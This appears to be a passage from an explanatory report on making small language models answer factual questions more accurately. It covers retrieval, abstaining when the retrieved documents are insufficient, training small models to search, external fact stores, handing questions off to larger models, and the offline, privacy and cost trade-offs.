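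Feldman and colleagues found that searching all of Wikipedia greatly improved even their 360-million-parameter model. They accepted an answer anywhere in the first 100 characters of the reply. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B the evidence that the 32-billion-parameter model had found, and its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%. The second figure covers only questions that the larger model had answered correctly, so it is somewhat inflated. Still, small models seem able to use good evidence. Finding that evidence, and coping when the search fails, seems harder.

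#### Documents that don't contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what larger models do when the retrieved documents are not sufficient, meaning that they don't contain enough information for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the documents sufficient. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions this way, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. In the MuSiQue dataset, 55% of the questions came with insufficient documents.

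Adding documents made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. These figures cover all questions, including those that the documents answered, so part of the fall is the intended effect of retrieval. Gemini abstained on every question when it had no documents, which also suggests that its abstentions didn't depend on the question.

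When the documents were insufficient, the models abstained more often than when they were sufficient, but they also gave many wrong answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of documents may raise a model's confidence. In *DeclineCraft*, however, retrieved passages made models abstain correctly more often. The smallest model in Joren and colleagues' main comparison made the most errors when documents were insufficient, but it has 27 billion parameters, well above the size of a small model.

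Making an app abstain whenever the documents are insufficient to answer a question would be too strict for the leading models, which still got 35–62% of such questions right. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap in the documents from memory. A small model stores fewer facts that could fill such gaps, so it would probably lose fewer right answers under the same rule.

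To decide when a model should answer, Joren and colleagues combined its own confidence with a judgement of whether the documents were sufficient. At equal attempt rates on HotpotQA, this raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions it attempted by more than 10 points in the range where it attempted the fewest. On MuSiQue, where that model got only 18% right overall, the combination did not help. The judge had 24 billion parameters, so a phone would need a much smaller one.

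Models fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" to some of the questions often got more answers right, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Training small models to search

If small models search too little, training might fix it. Liu and colleagues first had Qwen3-1.7B imitate successful searches by the 32-billion-parameter model. This helped only a little, because the teacher had answered part of many questions from memory and the student learned to do the same without having the facts. Distillation can cause a similar knowledge mismatch.

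They then told the teacher to act as if it knew nothing, and kept only the examples in which it searched for every fact. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for overlapping words. BrowseComp-Plus is a much harder research test. The delays are for HotpotQA.

| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | 1.7 | 42.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 s |
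| Qwen3 1.7B, imitating the teacher | 1.9 | 47.9 | 10.1 | 2.7 s |
| Qwen3 1.7B, always searching | 2.5 | 57.6 | 10.0 | 3.1 s |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 2.8 | 58.2 | 16.0 | 5.6 s |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained | 3.0 | 60.3 | 21.0 | 10.3 s |

By always searching, the small model matched one almost five times its size on HotpotQA. A version with 0.6 billion parameters improved even more, from 19.4 to 47.0. The larger models kept a clear lead on the harder test, so the training doesn't make up for everything a small model lacks.

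In all these tests, the small model also had help from the 32-billion-parameter model, which read the retrieved documents and passed on a summary of one to three sentences. The untrained small model had the same help, so the gain from training is real, but the complete system would not run on a phone. A small model that had to read the documents itself might gain less.

Training also made the model less sensitive to failed searches. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the search results with failures, the untrained model lost about 12 points, while the trained model that always searched lost about 2. It had learned to try another query instead of making up an answer.

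#### Should it ever answer from memory?

Liu and colleagues argue that a small model should always search. They trained a probe to estimate each model's confidence that it could answer a search query from memory, then made the model do so for the 5% of queries it was most confident about. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points on HotpotQA, and the trained small model lost 4.8. At 10% of queries, they lost 0.6 and 15 points. The 4.8-point loss is severe because, with about 2.5 searches per question, 5% of queries can affect at most 12% of questions.

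But this test required every model to answer a fixed share of queries, even when its confidence was low. With an ordinary confidence threshold, the small model would use its memory only when it was likely to be right, which might be almost never on questions like these but often on questions about capital cities. The result shows that a small model has few facts worth trusting over a search, but it doesn't establish whether the model's confidence can identify them.

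#### Learning by trial and error

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a still smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without a teacher model. They had it search Wikipedia to answer MuSiQue questions and based its reward only on its final answer. They then tested it on 51,713 questions from seven sets, six of which were not used in training. Its average share of exactly correct answers rose from 9% to 35% in the best run. They used the same test questions to choose the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates the scores somewhat. With equal training time, the averages for the three reward schemes ranged from 27% to 31%.

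The scheme that rewarded only exact answers did worst, probably because a model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts score the same. The same problem can stall abstention training. Partial credit for overlapping words gives near misses higher scores than answers that are far off. Jayadas and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because they didn't record how often all the attempts at a question scored the same.

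None of the three schemes rewarded "I don't know" more than a wrong answer, and one gave a tenth of a point for any answer in the right format. This training teaches a model to search but provides no incentive to abstain when the search fails. A developer could add that incentive by using Wei and colleagues' three rewards.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

Ordinary retrieval supplies documents to a model that has already used much of its capacity to store facts. Limited-memory language models are designed to avoid storing those facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced the design under the name "large memory language models" in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

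The paper distinguishes general knowledge from specific facts. It is general knowledge that Napoleon had a birthday and a mother, and a model can use this in many contexts. His exact birth date, 15 August 1769, is a specific fact that is useful in almost no other context. A helper model processed about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, marked the specific facts and copied them into a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry lists a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and 15 August 1769.

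The small model then trained on the marked text. Normally, training lowers a loss that adds up how badly the model predicted each token. Here the marked facts don't count:

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding text), summed over tokens outside the marked facts

So training teaches the model to write a database query where Napoleon's birth date would go, rather than to memorize the date. When the trained model writes such a query, the software inserts the value and the model continues writing.

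Zhao and colleagues had models write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. An ordinary model with 382 million parameters scored 14.0%, and a model of the same size with the database scored 31.9%. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0% from memory.

#### A larger store and a faster query

Feldman and colleagues, from the same group at Cornell, replaced the three-part entries with free-form snippets of text and built a store of about 240 million facts from Wikipedia. Their model produces a special marker instead of writing out a query, and the software uses the model's activations at that point to find the closest entry. To train this lookup, they paired each marked fact with a question it answers and trained the activations for the two to match.

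An ordinary model with 360 million parameters, trained on the same text, answered 1.3% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, and the version with the store answered 21.7%. On PopQA's rare subjects, the score rose from 18.9% to 50.6%. Both models scored about 55% on general language tests. When Feldman and colleagues switched off the store, the model's score on SimpleQA Verified fell to 0.5%, so almost all the gain came from the store.

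The small model's score of 21.7% is higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a public leaderboard, but this is weak evidence about the models, because the small one could look facts up and the large one could not. The score also counts only right answers, so a model that often abstains does badly on it. A fairer comparison is with ordinary retrieval, which brought the ordinary 360-million-parameter model to 15.3% on the same questions. Combining the two methods gave 27.8%.

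The model hardly ever misuses the right entry once it has it. Of 45 errors that Feldman and colleagues examined, 32 came from retrieving the wrong entry, 12 from failing to look up the right thing, and only one from misusing a correct entry. Some of the questions were ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, but the test's answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title, so ideally the model would have asked which one was meant.

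Forcing the model to look something up before every answer raised its scores by 3 to 6 points. But on PopQA, this corrected 101 wrong answers and made 63 correct answers wrong.

The store could also make abstaining easier. Each lookup produces a similarity score, and if the score is below 0.7, the software discards the match and lets the model continue from its weights. Those weights contain very few facts, so a guess is most likely to be wrong in these cases. An app could have the model abstain whenever the match is discarded, without relying on the model's own confidence. Wrong matches with high scores would still get through.

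#### Apple's memory banks

Pouransari and colleagues at Apple store facts in weights but don't load most of those weights for any given question. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 twice more, which gave 4,096 narrow topics. Each group at each level has its own block of extra weights. For each question, the software finds the closest group at each level and fetches its block, which widens the model's feed-forward layers. The main model, which they call the anchor, is always in use.

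Each block learns only from documents on its own topic, so text about other subjects can't overwrite the rare facts in it.

The table shows average scores on tests of specific knowledge. The model with the bank also had more training and slightly more weights, so Pouransari and colleagues included a control in which the model used one fixed block of the same size for every question.

| Main model | Fetched per question | Whole bank | Original model | With fixed block | With fetched blocks |
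|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 18M | 4.6B | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410M | 50M | 12.7B | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4B | 153M | 21.1B | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Fetching the right blocks therefore adds about 4 points at each size. The gain is far larger on pure recall of rare facts. For the fifth of chemical elements that the training text mentions least, the original 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time, compared with 83% for the version with memories. Developers can also add a bank to an existing model. Adding one to Google's Gemma 3 270M raised its score on the specific-knowledge tests from 34.3% to 38.2%, although training the bank took 1.1 trillion tokens.

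The limit on bits per parameter still applies to this design, and even the smallest bank has almost 29 times as many parameters as the model it serves. But a phone needs only the fetched blocks in its fast working memory and can keep the rest of the bank in ordinary storage.

The tests count only right answers, so they don't show what a model does when the relevant block is missing. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of a bank, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. A model that always gave a number would have been wrong on 80% of the questions.

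### Handing the question to a larger model

In a handoff, the small model answers when its confidence is above the threshold and the app sends the other questions to a larger model. If the small model costs c per question, the large one costs C, and the app passes on a share h of questions, the average cost is

c + hC

Trying the small model first is cheaper than sending every question to the large model as long as c is less than (1 − h)C. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and passes on 65% of questions, the average cost per question is 75% of C.

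Results from the smallest and largest Llama 2 models show what such a pair might achieve. After Cheng and colleagues' abstention training, the 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 65% of TriviaQA questions and got 6% wrong, while the 70-billion-parameter model got 58% right and 9% wrong. They didn't test the two as a pair, but if the large model gets right every question that the small one does, the pair would get between 52% and 58% right and between 9% and 15% wrong. It would need the large model only for the 65% of questions on which the small one abstained.

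The extra errors arise because the large model never receives the questions that the small one answers wrongly with high confidence. A small model that rarely abstains is therefore a poor choice to answer first. On the AA-Omniscience questions, Qwen3.5 9B abstained so rarely that it would have sent a larger model few questions, whereas the much smaller MiniCPM5-2B would have sent it most of them. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems that route questions to tools, although they didn't test such a system.

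Handing declined questions to a larger model also makes over-abstention much less harmful. If the small model declines a question it could have answered, the user still gets an answer, and the app's operator pays for one extra call. Abstention training that would ruin a stand-alone model could therefore work well when a larger model is available as a backup.

### The same 100 questions

Take the small model from the earlier example, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. It should answer from memory only the 20 questions on which it has a 90% chance of being right, which leaves 80 for search or a larger model.

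Suppose a search finds a passage with the answer for 60 of those 80 questions, and the model uses these passages to answer 54 correctly and 6 incorrectly. Depending on its training, the model might abstain on all of the other 20, or abstain on 10 and answer 10 incorrectly.

Suppose the small model hands off to the larger model from the same example, which has a 90% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly, including the small model's best 20. It answers 40 of the 80 questions handed to it, gets 36 right and 4 wrong, and abstains on the rest.

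| Approach | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Calls to large model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain only | 18 | 2 | 80 | 0 | 12 |
| Search, but guess on half of the failed searches | 72 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Search, and abstain when it fails | 72 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 48 |
| Hand off | 54 | 6 | 40 | 80 | 36 |
| Search, then hand off the failed searches | 81 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 54 |

Searching quadruples the number of right answers, but a model that guesses after half of its failed searches scores only 6 points more than one that never searches. Abstaining on those questions instead adds another 30 points. So a small model still needs to be trained to abstain, even with retrieval. The 10 extra errors here are of the kind that Joren and colleagues observed.

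The ranking of the rows depends on how often the search finds the answer. If it found the answer for only 20 of the 80 questions, and the model read the passages equally well and abstained on the rest, the score would be 24 and handing off would be better. Handing off matches the large model's own score of 36 with 20% fewer calls. The last row may be optimistic because it assumes that the large model does as well on the failed searches as on the other questions, and facts that are hard to find are often hard to remember.

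The saving looks small because every question in the example is about a fact. If the phone assistant got 900 requests to rewrite or sort text for every 100 factual questions, it would hand off 80 of the 1,000 requests and handle the other 920 itself.

### Offline use, privacy, delay and cost

A phone without a connection can't reach a larger model or search the web, so it can only retrieve what is stored on the device. General knowledge takes a lot of room. Jayadas and colleagues' search index for Wikipedia needed about 65 gigabytes of working memory in its exact form and 16 gigabytes when compressed. The settings that Feldman and colleagues report imply that the search keys for their 240 million facts take up about 58 gigabytes, not counting the facts themselves, while their model takes up less than one. Apple's banks need 9 to 42 gigabytes, but this is ordinary storage, and phones have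 more of that than working memory. Apple estimates that a hypothetical phone-like device could load the relevant blocks in 38 milliseconds.

Retrieval is much easier for a narrow subject. At 1,000 characters per museum, an offline guide to 100,000 museums would need about 100 megabytes of text, and a simple word search could find the right entry. The app's model doesn't need to have stored opening years, as long as it looks them up every time and reports when an entry is missing.

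Privacy can also rule out a web search or a handoff to a larger model. A web search reveals the subject of a question, which is too much for some questions about health or work. A handoff usually reveals more, because the larger model needs the whole request and perhaps the conversation or document it refers to. Searching files on the phone reveals nothing to anyone else.

Search also takes time and computation. In Liu and colleagues' tests on server hardware, searching for every question raised the small model's average delay from 1.8 to 3.1 seconds, still less than a third of the 32-billion-parameter model's delay. Jayadas and colleagues' 0.8-billion-parameter model used about 6,400 tokens per question before training and 3,700 after its best training run, while a direct answer might take 20. On a phone, generating those extra tokens uses battery power. According to Apple, adding Wikipedia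 passages raises the computation for a question by about 70%, and adding fetched memory blocks raises it by about 10%.

The best use of an abstention therefore depends on whether the phone is online. If it is, the abstention can trigger a search or a handoff to a larger model before the user sees any reply. If the phone is offline and a search of the device has failed, the app can save the question and look up the answer when the phone reconnects.
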